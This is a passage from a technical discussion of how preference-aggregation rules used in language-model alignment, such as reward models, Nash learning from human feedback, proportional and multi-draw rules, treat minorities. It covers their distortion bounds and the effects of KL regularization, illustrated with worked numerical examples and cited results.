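A minority may care more about avoiding its last choice than about getting its favourite. In the earlier example, two annotators rank red ≻ green ≻ blue and three rank blue ≻ red ≻ green. The reward model selects red, which nobody ranks last, while the maximal lottery selects blue, which two of the five rank last.

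The case for red is that it gives the three annotators in the majority their second choice, whereas blue gives the other two their third. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda's rule generally favours broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, even when a polarizing response would win the direct vote. They also report the standard objection that the rule rewards blandness, since a hedged answer that everyone finds tolerable can outscore a distinctive one that many people love and many others dislike. The protection for the minority is also fragile, because the reward model switches to blue once green is removed.

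The case for blue is that three of the five people prefer it to red. Choosing red lets two people overrule three, and the rankings alone don't show whether the two feel more strongly. Majority rule also gives the same answer regardless of which weaker alternatives the developer sampled.

This defence works best when different people are in the majority on different questions, since everyone then wins some of the time. If the same 51 per cent prevail on every prompt, the other 49 per cent always lose. An unrestricted equilibrium policy treats each prompt separately, so it does not compensate a group for losing on one question by favouring it on another.

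Majority rule can also produce compromise. When three equal groups have different favourites but share c as their second choice, the maximal lottery always returns c, as shown earlier, and random dictatorship never does. A rule that guarantees either a minority's favourite or a response that every group can accept can therefore exclude the other.

### Matching a target distribution

One way to give the 49 per cent a share is to decide in advance how often the policy should return each response, and then design a game with that distribution as its equilibrium. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, a natural target is

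π*(y) = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(z), summed over all responses z

which gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 in the two-response example. Researchers call this preference matching. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff of a certain practical kind can achieve it. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The payoff is a constant C whenever both players return the same response.
- When the players return different responses y and y′, the payoff is f(π*(y)/π*(y′)) for some smooth function f.
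- Neither C nor f depends on the target or on the number of responses n.
- For every target that gives each response a positive probability, the target must be the first player's only equilibrium policy.

The payoff uses ratios because pairwise comparisons are enough to estimate them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, π*(y)/π*(y′) equals P(y ≻ y′)/P(y′ ≻ y). Computing π*(y) itself would require a sum over every possible response.

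If the equilibrium is unique, the target policy must earn the same expected payoff against every response. Tracking how these payoffs change as the target varies leaves only functions of the form f(x) = A + B log x + D/x. The expected payoff against a response y is then

a constant + [C − A + (n − 1)D] π*(y) − B log π*(y)

This is equal across responses for every target only if B and the expression in square brackets are both zero. The bracketed expression is zero for every n only if D = 0 and C = A. But then every outcome has the same payoff, so every policy is an equilibrium and the target isn't unique.

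Matching is possible if the payoff may depend on n, the number of responses. Shi and colleagues use C = n − 1 and f(x) = −1/x. For the 51–49 split, the first player gets 1 when the two responses agree, about −0.96 for returning y against y′, and about −1.04 for returning y′ against y. The equilibrium policy returns y 51 per cent of the time. For text, though, n is enormous and unknown. With the 10⁹⁴ responses of the earlier example, the payoff for agreement would have to be about 10⁹⁴.

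The theorem limits only games of this form, not preference matching in general. A policy that maximizes its average reward plus entropy has exactly the target distribution. Shi and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to define the target when the Bradley–Terry formula fails. Under the target, duplicating a response also increases the combined probability of the copies, for the same reason that adding "feline" took probability from "dog" earlier.

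### Proportional shares from pairwise comparisons

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* sets a more flexible standard, based on the share w(y) of annotators who rank response y first. A rule satisfies population-proportional alignment if

π(y) ≥ α w(y) for every response y

where α is positive but may depend on the profile. Random dictatorship achieves α = 1. The 51–49 example shows that the maximal lottery and Borda's rule can't guarantee any positive α. In fact, no rule that always returns the Condorcet winner can, because the 49 per cent would have to get something.

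A developer who has only pairwise comparisons cannot achieve exact proportionality. For example, the two populations described at the start have identical preference matrices, but half the annotators rank b first in one population and none do in the other.

The matrix does limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to each rival, so w(y) can't exceed y's worst result:

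u(y) = the smallest P(y ≻ y′) over all rivals y′

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* returns each response with probability u(y) divided by the sum of all these bounds. It achieves α of at least one over that sum, which a developer can compute from the data. This gives the following results for the examples so far:

| Population | Share of first places | Maximal lottery | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
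| 51–49 split (y, y′) | 0.51, 0.49 | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| Five annotators (red, blue, green) | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 |
| Twelve annotators (a, b, c) | 0.33, 0.25, 0.42 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.42 |
| 99 annotators (a, b, c, d) | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.48 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.33 |
| Three groups, shared second choice (a, b, d, c) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 |

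In the last row, the rule gives 40 per cent to a response that nobody ranks first, because the matrix is also consistent with many people ranking it first. If all M responses tie with one another, half the annotators might rank any one of them first and the other half rank it last. Therefore, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

The rule satisfies monotonicity and never returns a response that everyone ranks below some other response. A group that makes up a share w of annotators also can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

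However, the rule isn't cloning consistent. If the language model generates a copy of c in the twelve-annotator example, both versions have a bound of 5/12, and the probability of choosing c or its copy is 0.59, up from 0.42 for c alone. Proportionality is also a drawback when some annotators are wrong. If 5 per cent of them prefer an answer with a factual error, a proportional policy gives that answer to one user in twenty, including users who would never have chosen it.

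A developer can move the rule towards majority rule by making probabilities proportional to u(y)e^(βu(y)). At β = 0 this is the proportional rule. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest bound u(y), which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. For the 51–49 split, β = 100 gives the majority response a probability of about 0.88.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* tests the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The equilibrium policy beat a random choice of film 77 per cent of the time and the reward-maximizing policy 78 per cent, but both had an α of zero. Because α measures the worst-served group, this means that at least one group never got its favourite, though other minorities may have. The proportional rule won only 60 per cent of the time but had an α of 0.49.

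The results for language models are weaker. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on the colour preferences of 1,000 simulated annotators. The baseline was direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It won 86 per cent of comparisons with the original model, but its α was zero to four decimal places. The proportional rule won 62 per cent with an α of 0.09, so its worst-served group still got its colour less than a tenth as often as the group's size would warrant. In a larger experiment with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the proportional rule led on α by 0.50 to 0.38 when two simulated groups wanted different styles, but only by 0.14 to 0.13 when they wanted different levels of expertise. Neither experiment included an equilibrium policy.

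### Learning several reward functions

Another approach replaces the single reward model with a set of them. Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed in 2025 calibrating the set to annotators' disagreement. If 30 per cent of annotators prefer y to y′, then reward functions with 30 per cent of the total weight should score y higher. For a 51–49 split, two reward functions with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 are enough. A developer could train a policy for each reward function, then pick one at random or let users choose.

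Calibration doesn't determine the set uniquely, since the two populations with identical matrices correspond to two calibrated sets. If the developer draws a function at random from the set and returns its top response, one set yields a or c with probability one half each, and the other yields b or c with probability one half each. The developer also has to train and store several models.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses several rewards to protect the worst-off group. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, it infers groups of annotators and their rewards with the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between sorting the data into groups and refitting each group's rewards. It then trains the policy to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups.

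In the five-annotator example, suppose each person's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Returning red two thirds of the time and blue one third gives both groups an average of 2/3, the highest possible minimum. The smaller group's favourite appears twice as often as the larger group's. The objective does not depend on group size, so with two opposed responses a group of 1 per cent would get half of the probability, provided the method identified it as a group. The result also depends on comparing rewards between groups. Pairwise choices determine Bradley–Terry rewards only up to an added constant, so the developer must choose that constant for each group.

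### Showing each user several responses

All these methods produce a single response, so making one group's preferred response more likely leaves less probability for the others. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, relax this constraint by letting the model draw k responses and the user pick a favourite. They ask how often the user will like at least one of the k responses as much as a rival model's single response. The best rate that any method can guarantee in general is k/(k + 1), which is one half for one response, two thirds for two and four fifths for four.

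Independent draws from one suitably trained policy achieve this rate. In a game with k + 1 players, each player draws a response for the same user and scores if the user strictly prefers it to all the others. This game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. By symmetry, each player then scores with probability at most 1/(k + 1), and no player can do better by switching. So a rival policy's response beats all k draws from the equilibrium policy with probability at most 1/(k + 1). With k = 1, this is the NLHF game.

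Drawing repeatedly from the NLHF policy doesn't achieve the same thing. Cai and Zheng prove that for any small ε, some population has a unique equilibrium policy whose k draws lose to a rival response at least 1/2 − ε of the time, however large k is. In the 51–49 split, for example, every draw is y, so 49 per cent of users still prefer y′ after seeing a hundred samples. Mixing doesn't solve the problem either, because in the example with 99 annotators the policy draws a, b and c but never d, which 48 annotators prefer to all three.

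For two draws and a 51–49 split, the new game's equilibrium policy returns y about 50.5 per cent of the time. Each group then sees its preferred response at least once in about three quarters of cases. More generally, if a share w of annotators rank a response first, it must appear among the k draws with probability at least

1 − 1/((k + 1)w)

With four draws, this guarantees that d appears at least 59 per cent of the time. A response with fewer than a fifth of first-place rankings has no such guarantee. When there are only two responses, showing both y and y′ would serve everyone, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with k. Cai and Zheng therefore prefer independent draws, which also suit existing training methods and can run in parallel.

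The policy is less suitable when the user sees only one response. If it was trained for four draws, its guaranteed win rate with one draw is 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the ordinary equilibrium. The theory also has not been tested on language models. Self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach the equilibrium of a game with more than two players. However, Cai and Zheng show that a two-player version, with k draws against one, has the same optimal win rate, and that a known algorithm converges to its solution in the limit.

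Someone must also choose among the responses. Users may not want to read four answers to every question, and Cai and Zheng suggest that a second model could predict each user's choice. That model would have to distinguish between users, because if it learned only from pooled comparisons, it would pick y for everyone, including the 49 per cent who prefer another response.

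## Welfare loss measured by distortion

A response preferred by 51 per cent of annotators can have a much lower average utility than the alternative, because votes don't record how much each side cares. Suppose each annotator assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1. The 51 per cent who prefer a to b value a at 0.01 and b at 0, while the other 49 per cent value b at 1 and a at 0. The average utility is 0.0051 for a and 0.49 for b, which is about 96 times as much. If everyone reports their preference accurately, the maximal lottery and a reward-maximizing policy still always return a. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number can make the ratio arbitrarily large without changing any votes.

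Distortion measures this loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule achieves, over all utilities that fit the assumptions about annotators. A perfect rule has distortion 1. In this example, the maximal lottery's distortion is infinite.

### How random choices reveal intensity

Annotators who barely care about a comparison tend to answer it inconsistently, so inconsistent answers are evidence of a weak preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each annotator has their own utilities u and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))), where σ is the logistic function and η sets how sharply choices follow utility differences. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to each person separately instead of to the whole population.

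If η is 4.6, an annotator picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1 per cent of the time. In the opening example, the 51 per cent then choose a slightly more than half the time, while the 49 per cent choose b 99 per cent of the time. Overall, b wins 73 per cent of comparisons, so the maximal lottery always returns b.

Some loss remains, however, because large utility differences have less than proportional effects on choices. Suppose 2.3 per cent of annotators value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With η = 4.6, every pair splits evenly. But a's average utility is 0.023, about 2.34 times that of any other response. Relabelling the responses produces other populations with exactly the same data, so no rule can find a except by luck. With many responses, luck hardly helps, and every rule loses a factor of about 2.34 on some population.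 For general η, the factor is

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is close to η/2 when η is large. (Theorists write this as (1/2 + o(1))η, where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero.)

This lower bound holds for every rule if each annotator makes one comparison. If each makes two or more, a rule could use the fact that the same few people always choose a. The bound still applies to any rule that gives a response that loses to all m − 1 others a probability of at most 1/m, which includes maximal lotteries and Borda's rule.

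### Why the maximal lottery attains the bound

Gölz and colleagues' proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η

The choice probability, as a function of the utility difference, has slope η/4 at zero and average slope ηℓ between 0 and 1. The curve flattens as the difference grows, so ℓ is at most 1/4. If u ≥ v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most η(u − v)/4, and replacing v/4 with ℓv can only increase this bound. If u < v, the left side is at most ηℓ(u − v), and replacing ℓu with u/4 can only increase this bound.

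Let p be a maximal lottery and q the lottery with the highest average utility. Averaging both sides over annotators and over draws from both lotteries turns the left side into p's win rate against q minus one half, which is never negative because p is a maximal lottery. The right side becomes η(W(p)/4 − ℓW(q)), where W is average utility. So W(q)/W(p) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which matches the lower bound on what any rule can guarantee from one comparison per annotator.

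For Borda's rule, and therefore for an unrestricted reward model whose policy maximizes reward, the proof needs the inequality twice, and the upper bound is the square of the factor:

| η | How often an annotator picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Maximal lottery | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

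Borda's exact distortion is unknown, but with three or more responses it is always higher than the maximal lottery's. For large η, it is at least about η, roughly twice the maximal lottery's.

### Limited policies and uneven comparisons

When training limits how far a policy can move from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy within the same KL distance. The proof for the maximal lottery barely changes, because if both players must stay within that distance, the best such policy is still a possible opponent. The equilibrium policy therefore can't lose to it, and the distortion factor is the same. The guarantee also covers training with a KL penalty, because the penalized equilibrium also solves the game constrained to the KL distance it reaches.

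Reward-based training can do exponentially worse under the same constraint. Suppose η is 10 and one annotator in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility of a is 500 times that of b, and 73 per cent of annotators choose a over b. But b beats c in 0.0245 per cent of comparisons and a beats c in 0.0223 per cent, because the rare annotator nearly always chooses b over c. If c comes up more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c determine which of a and b gets the higher fitted reward, and b does.

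The error is harmless as long as the policy can return c. But suppose the reference policy almost never returns c and splits the remaining probability evenly between a and b. A KL limit of log 2 lets the policy move to either a or b but not to c. The reward-trained policy then returns b almost every time, and the equilibrium policy returns a.

The example depends on comparisons that differ greatly from the reference policy's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is when the two match. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 sequel, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

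These results also assume that the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently. If developers choose pairs differently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded for any η. Suppose, for example, that responses form a long chain and annotators almost always compare neighbours, so that each fitted reward is the previous one plus the log-odds of a single comparison. For one per cent of annotators, the value of a response rises in small steps along the chain to 1, drops to 0 at the next response, and then starts rising again. The other annotators value every response in the chain at 0.

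With η = 4.6, the small steps up add 0.046 to the reward, but the single large drop subtracts only 0.020. After about 175 climbs, the rewards exceed that of a response that everyone values at 1 and annotators compare only with the start of the chain. The reward-maximizing policy then achieves at most a hundredth of the highest possible average utility. The game avoids this because it uses each pair's win rate regardless of how often the pair comes up, and its bound still holds.

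### How far the guarantee carries

The guarantee depends on annotators making fewer errors when their preferences are stronger. If they instead pick the wrong response 10 per cent of the time, however strong their preference, a wins in the opening example with 50.8 per cent of the vote, and the distortion is infinite again. The model also gives everyone the same η. If annotators differ in how carefully they work, a careless annotator's choices look the same in the data as those of a nearly indifferent one.

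A ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Choices can't reveal this because they depend only on differences in utility. In the population where every rule loses a factor of 2.34, the absolute loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With a KL penalty, the benchmark changes with the policy. A policy that stays identical to the reference is compared only with itself, so its distortion is 1. The guarantee therefore can't show whether the penalty is too strong.

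Even without a penalty, the benchmark is a single lottery for all users. If half of them value a at 1 and b at 0, and the other half the reverse, every lottery over a and b has an average utility of 1/2 and counts as optimal. A policy that chose between a and b according to the type of user could achieve 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train such a policy using possibly overlapping groups that the developer specifies in advance. It achieves the same worst-case factor for every group at once, relative to the best single lottery for that group. For a group whose members share a favourite, the distortion approaches 1, provided the policy is free to return it.

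Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure utility. On average, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.28 under NLHF and 1.08 under the group-based policy. Both figures are small, but four coffees are a much easier case than open-ended text.

### Costs as distances

A different assumption limits the loss even when annotators never choose at random. Metric distortion treats annotators and responses as points in an unknown space. The distance from an annotator to a response measures how bad the response is for that annotator, so annotators rank nearer responses higher. The distortion of a rule is now the expected average distance from annotators to the response it selects, divided by the smallest average distance to any response, again in the worst case.

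The triangle inequality rules out extremes like the opening example. If people who barely prefer a to b are close to both, then a and b must be close to each other, so nobody can care much which one wins.

Suppose two annotators disagree about two responses, a and b, and a deterministic rule returns a. The annotator who prefers a could be halfway between the responses, at distance 1 from each, and the other could be at b. The total distance from the annotators is then 1 + 2 = 3 for a and 1 for b, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. Tossing a coin gives an expected total distance of 2, twice that of b, and by symmetry no randomized rule can guarantee a distortion below 2 here.

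*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) proved that a maximal lottery's distortion is at most 3. Frank (2026) outlines a short proof in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*. Let o be the response with the lowest average cost. For any distance t, let I be the set of responses within t of o. Draw an annotator at random and a response j from the maximal lottery.

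- Let A be the probability that j is outside I and the annotator ranks everything in I above it. This must happen whenever j costs the annotator over t more than o does, since a response in I costs at most t more than o.
- Let B be the probability that the annotator ranks some response outside I above o. By the triangle inequality, this can happen only if the annotator is more than t/2 from o.

If A ≤ B for every t, then summing over all distances shows that the lottery's average extra cost is at most twice the cost of o, so its total cost is at most three times that of o.

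To compare A and B, let s be the probability that the lottery returns something outside I. Every response the lottery uses ties with it, so the part of the lottery inside I ties with the part outside. An annotator therefore ranks all of I above an outside draw at most half the time, and A ≤ s/2. (If the whole lottery is outside I, this follows because o can't beat the lottery.)

An outside draw beats o with probability at most B. An inside draw x beats o with probability at most 1/2 + B, because for any outside draw y, someone who ranks x above o must rank x above y or y above o. The lottery as a whole wins at least half the time against o, so

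1/2 ≤ sB + (1 − s)(1/2 + B) = 1/2 + B − s/2

and hence s/2 ≤ B. Together, the two steps give A ≤ B.

No rule that uses only pairwise vote shares can guarantee less than 3, so the maximal lottery is optimal for the data that NLHF uses. Other rules compare as follows:

- Random dictatorship has distortion 3 − 2/n with n annotators, which is hardly better than 3 for a large population.
- The best deterministic rules also achieve 3, but they need more than pairwise shares. In one of them, Plurality Veto, each response starts with a point for every first-place vote. Annotators take turns removing a point from the response they like least among those with points left, and the last one to run out wins.
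- Copeland's rule, which describes a reward model fitted to majority labels, has distortion 5.

The distortion of Borda's rule has no fixed bound. Suppose nine people rank o first, x second and nine other responses after that, while a tenth ranks x first, the nine others next and o last. Borda's rule picks x, which wins 91 individual comparisons to o's 90. If the nine people are at o, the tenth is at distance 1 from every response, and all the other responses are at distance 2 from o, the total distance is 1 for o and 19 for x. Adding more responses allows worse ratios. The maximal lottery always returns o here.

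The maximal lottery's bound of 3 applies to the average over its draws, but there is also a bound on each draw. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, prove that no response in the lottery's support has a total distance from people of more than 4 + √17 (about 8.1) times the minimum. Random dictatorship has no such bound on individual draws. If 999 people are at one response and one person is at another, it can return the second, whose total distance is 999 times that of the first.

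### Randomized rules below three

A mixture of lotteries can have a distortion below 3 if the lotteries do badly in different situations. The proof above also gives A ≤ s/2 ≤ 1/2, so the maximal lottery does relatively well when B is large. Frank combines it with a veto lottery that does well when B is small. In the veto lottery, each response starts with a score equal to its share of first places, and all annotators continuously reduce the score of their least favourite among the responses left. Each response's probability is proportional to its average score over the process. For this lottery, A ≤ B². The average of the two bounds never exceeds ¾B, so an even mixture has an extra cost of at most 3/2 times the minimum and a distortion of at most 5/2.

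*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) independently reaches the same result and shows that changing the weights of the mixture doesn't help. In one case the maximal lottery's distortion approaches 3 and the veto lottery's approaches 2, and in another these values are reversed.

Later work reduced distortion further by changing the game instead of mixing rules. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies stable lotteries, the equilibria of the multi-draw game that Cai and Zheng used to choose several responses to show each user. If a developer finds the equilibrium for two draws but draws only once, the distortion is 7/3. Finding that equilibrium requires knowing how often each response is the favourite among three, which pairwise comparisons don't provide.

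| Randomized rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 3 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with a random annotator's favourite from a restricted set (2023) | at most 2.753 |
| Even mixture of maximal lottery and veto lottery (August 2026) | 2.5 |
| Stable lottery for two draws | 2.333 |
| Stable lottery with a random number of draws (August 2026) | at most 2.1441 |
| Stable lottery with a general weighting of ranks (September 2026) | at most 2.1248 |
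| Lower bound for every randomized rule | 2.1126 |

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) introduces the random number of draws and proves that no rule of that type can guarantee a distortion below 2.136. The general weighting replaces the chance that a response beats several draws with another increasing function of how highly an annotator ranks the response relative to the lottery.

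Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that some lottery over just two candidates always has metric distortion below 3, but only by a minuscule amount. They add that no rule that randomizes over two candidates can guarantee less than 7/3.

### Unit-sum utilities and the choice of a standard

The classical form of distortion assumes deterministic answers and utilities that add up to one for each annotator (the unit-sum rule). *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) explains that without some such restriction, rankings provide little information about average utility. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) notes that the rule is equivalent to allowing any utilities and then dividing each person's by their total, so that everyone has the same weight. In the 51–49 split, the unit-sum rule limits the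 loss from choosing a to a factor of 2.9.

With more responses, the maximal lottery has infinite distortion in this setting. In the earlier example, where three equal groups have different favourites but all rank c second, the maximal lottery always returns c. If everyone values their favourite at 1 and the rest at 0, c has no value to anyone. Borda's rule and every rule that always returns the Condorcet winner also have infinite distortion. Ghasemi and colleagues report that with m responses, the lowest distortion achievable by a deterministic rule grows like m², and the lowest achievable by a randomized rule grows like √m. Plurality, which picks the response with the most first places, achieves the deterministic optimum.

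The maximal lottery has optimal distortion if annotators follow individual Bradley–Terry models, no better distortion than the best deterministic rules if costs are distances, and unbounded distortion under unit-sum utilities. Gölz and colleagues count the last result against the classical framework, because that framework favours plurality, a rule that social choice theorists widely disregard. They also question whether distances model taste well. If one person likes both poetry and legal analysis, and another likes poetry, the triangle inequality implies that the second person must like legal analysis fairly well too.

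A developer would therefore need evidence about how annotators choose before using distortion to choose between rules. The case for the game over a fitted reward model is strongest when comparisons are uneven, because the reward model's loss can then be unbounded under the same choice model that gives the game a small bound. A difference such as 2.5 versus 3 is a weaker reason to prefer one rule, since it concerns worst cases that may never arise.

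Distortion also measures welfare by average utility. A response worth 0.5 to everyone has the same average as one worth 0.9 to half the population and 0.1 to the other half, though many people would prefer the first. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong, opposing preferences. Under some conditions on how utilities depend on features of the responses, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of preferences. A developer could then optimize a measure that favours more equal outcomes, such as the product of everyone's utilities.

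## The effect of KL regularization on the axioms

The axioms discussed so far concern the exact maximal lottery, but developers usually train with a penalty for leaving the reference policy μ. Munos and colleagues define the penalized payoff of a policy π against an opponent π′ as

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers π's response, and KL(π, μ) is the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)) over all responses y. Each player pays for its own distance from μ and gains from the opponent's. This changes which lottery is the equilibrium, and with it the list of axioms that the policy satisfies.

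### One equilibrium for each prompt

If the opponent π′ is fixed, its own penalty is a constant, so the best reply π maximizes

Σ π(y) [P(y ≻ π′) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))], summed over all y

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help. The expression in brackets must therefore have the same value for every response. The game treats both players alike and has an equilibrium in which they use the same policy. Setting π′ = π gives

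π(y) = μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A response gains probability relative to μ according to how often it beats the policy itself.

Only one policy solves this equation. Suppose p and q both do. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log p(y) − log q(y) = [P(y ≻ p) − P(y ≻ q)]/τ + a constant

Multiplying both sides by p(y) − q(y) and summing over y removes the constant, because both policies' probabilities add up to one. The rest of the right-hand side becomes (p − q)ᵀM(p − q)/(2τ), which is zero because M(y, y′) = −M(y′, y). The left-hand side must then also be zero, but each of its terms is positive unless p(y) = q(y). So p and q are the same policy, whereas the game without a penalty can have infinitely many equilibria.

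### A majority against the reference policy

Suppose μ returns a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer b. Whatever mixture the policy uses, b's win rate against it is 0.1 higher than a's, so

π(b)/π(a) = (0.1/0.9) × e^(0.1/τ)

| τ | Factor by which the votes multiply b's odds | Probability of b | Share who must prefer b for it to reach one half |
|---|---|---|---|
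| 0.125 | 2.2 | 20% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% | 72% |
| 0.0455 | 9.0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% | 54% |
| 0.008 | 268,000 | over 99.99% | 52% |

Response b is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always returns it. The regularized policy never returns b with certainty, and for τ above about 0.046 it returns a more often than b. If τ is above 0.23, it returns b less than half the time even when every annotator prefers b. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) notes that Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results for 0.008, where a 60 per cent majority easily outweighs this reference policy.

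Condorcet consistency returns as τ falls to zero. Holliday and colleagues prove that the regularized equilibrium can then only approach maximal lotteries, and that if there are several, it approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from μ. To see why, let p be any maximal lottery. The regularized equilibrium π doesn't lose to p in the penalized game, and it can't beat p without the penalty, so KL(π, μ) is at most KL(p, μ). In the earlier example with yellow, an even reference policy gives a limit of about 27 per cent red, 36 per cent blue, 18 per cent green and 18 per cent yellow. Nash averaging selects the same equilibrium, which is the most evenly spread one.

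For a fixed τ, the penalized game limits how badly the policy can lose. An opponent who always returns y pays a penalty of τ log(1/μ(y)), so annotators prefer y to the policy's response with probability at most

1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y))

At τ = 0.008, a response with a reference probability of one in a million wins at most 61 per cent of the time. For a specific long text with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁴, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it does not limit the win rate.

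Holliday and colleagues show that real reference probabilities can be extreme. For sets of four candidate responses, they computed the probability that a language model would generate each one in full, then rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one. In one case the least likely candidate had a reference probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵¹. At τ = 0.01, votes can raise the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, so that candidate's probability would stay below one in a million even if every annotator ranked it first.

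### From Borda to the maximal lottery

When τ is large, π stays close to μ, so P(y ≻ π) is almost the same as P(y ≻ μ). The policy's small departures from μ then follow each response's average win rate against μ, which is a Borda score with comparison responses drawn from μ. Raising τ therefore moves NLHF towards Borda-style scoring, the kind of rule it was meant to replace.

In the earlier example with five annotators, blue is the Condorcet winner and red has the highest Borda score. With a uniform reference policy, the regularized equilibrium returns red most often when τ is above 0.43. At τ = 0.43, it returns red and blue 40 per cent of the time each and green 20 per cent. At τ = 0.1, it returns blue 64 per cent of the time, red 31 per cent and green 5 per cent.

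By contrast, maximizing a learned reward under a KL penalty gives a policy proportional to μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), where the rewards r don't depend on τ. With a uniform reference policy μ, red stays ahead of blue at every τ, and lowering τ increases red's lead.

### Merged groups, copies and unanimous preferences

Population consistency still holds if both groups and the merged population use the same μ and τ. If π is the regularized equilibrium for each of two groups, it doesn't lose to any opponent in either penalized game. The merged game's payoff is a weighted average of the two payoffs, with the same penalties, so π doesn't lose there either. Because the regularized equilibrium is unique, the merged population chooses only π, which satisfies the stronger reinforcement axiom that maximal lotteries violate.

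Exact copies have equal win rates against every policy, so the regularized equilibrium multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. If a copy takes part of the original's reference probability, their combined probability equals the original's earlier probability, and the other candidates' probabilities don't change. But if the developer lists a few candidates, adds a copy of b with the same reference weight as b, and rescales, the odds of returning b or its copy are twice the earlier odds of returning b. In the example with a and b, this raises the probability from 23 to 38 per cent at τ = 0.1.

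For a model that generates text freely, μ already assigns some probability to every wording, so listing another one adds nothing. The relevant quantity is the total probability under μ of all wordings that annotators regard as equivalent. This total can be large even if each text is extremely unlikely, so the bound on losses is more useful for long answers than it looks.

A subtler problem arises when annotators don't regard the versions of a response as equivalent. Suppose b comes in two versions with a reference probability of 0.05 each, every annotator prefers the better version, and the comparison with a is unchanged. At τ = 0.02, the two versions together have a probability of 89 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for b as a single response, because almost all of the probability has to come from the better version, which starts with only half of b's reference probability. So the regularized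 equilibrium is neither cloning consistent for blocks in general nor composition consistent. If the policy uses a block with probability s, and one of its two members beats the other by a margin m, the votes multiply the winner's odds against the other member by e^(sm/(2τ)). The contest inside the block therefore works as if the penalty were τ/s, so the choice within the block stays closer to μ the less often the policy uses it.

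Unanimity weakens in a similar way. Even if everyone prefers x to y, the regularized policy returns y with positive probability whenever μ does, but x gains more relative to μ:

[π(x)/μ(x)] / [π(y)/μ(y)] ≥ exp((π(x) + π(y))/(2τ))

The exponent comes from comparisons against x and y themselves, where x's win rate is one half higher than y's. Against any other response, x does at least as well as y. The inequality concerns only gains relative to μ, so y can still be the more common response. For example, if everyone prefers b to a but μ(b) is 0.001, a policy trained with τ = 0.1 returns response a 87 per cent of the time.

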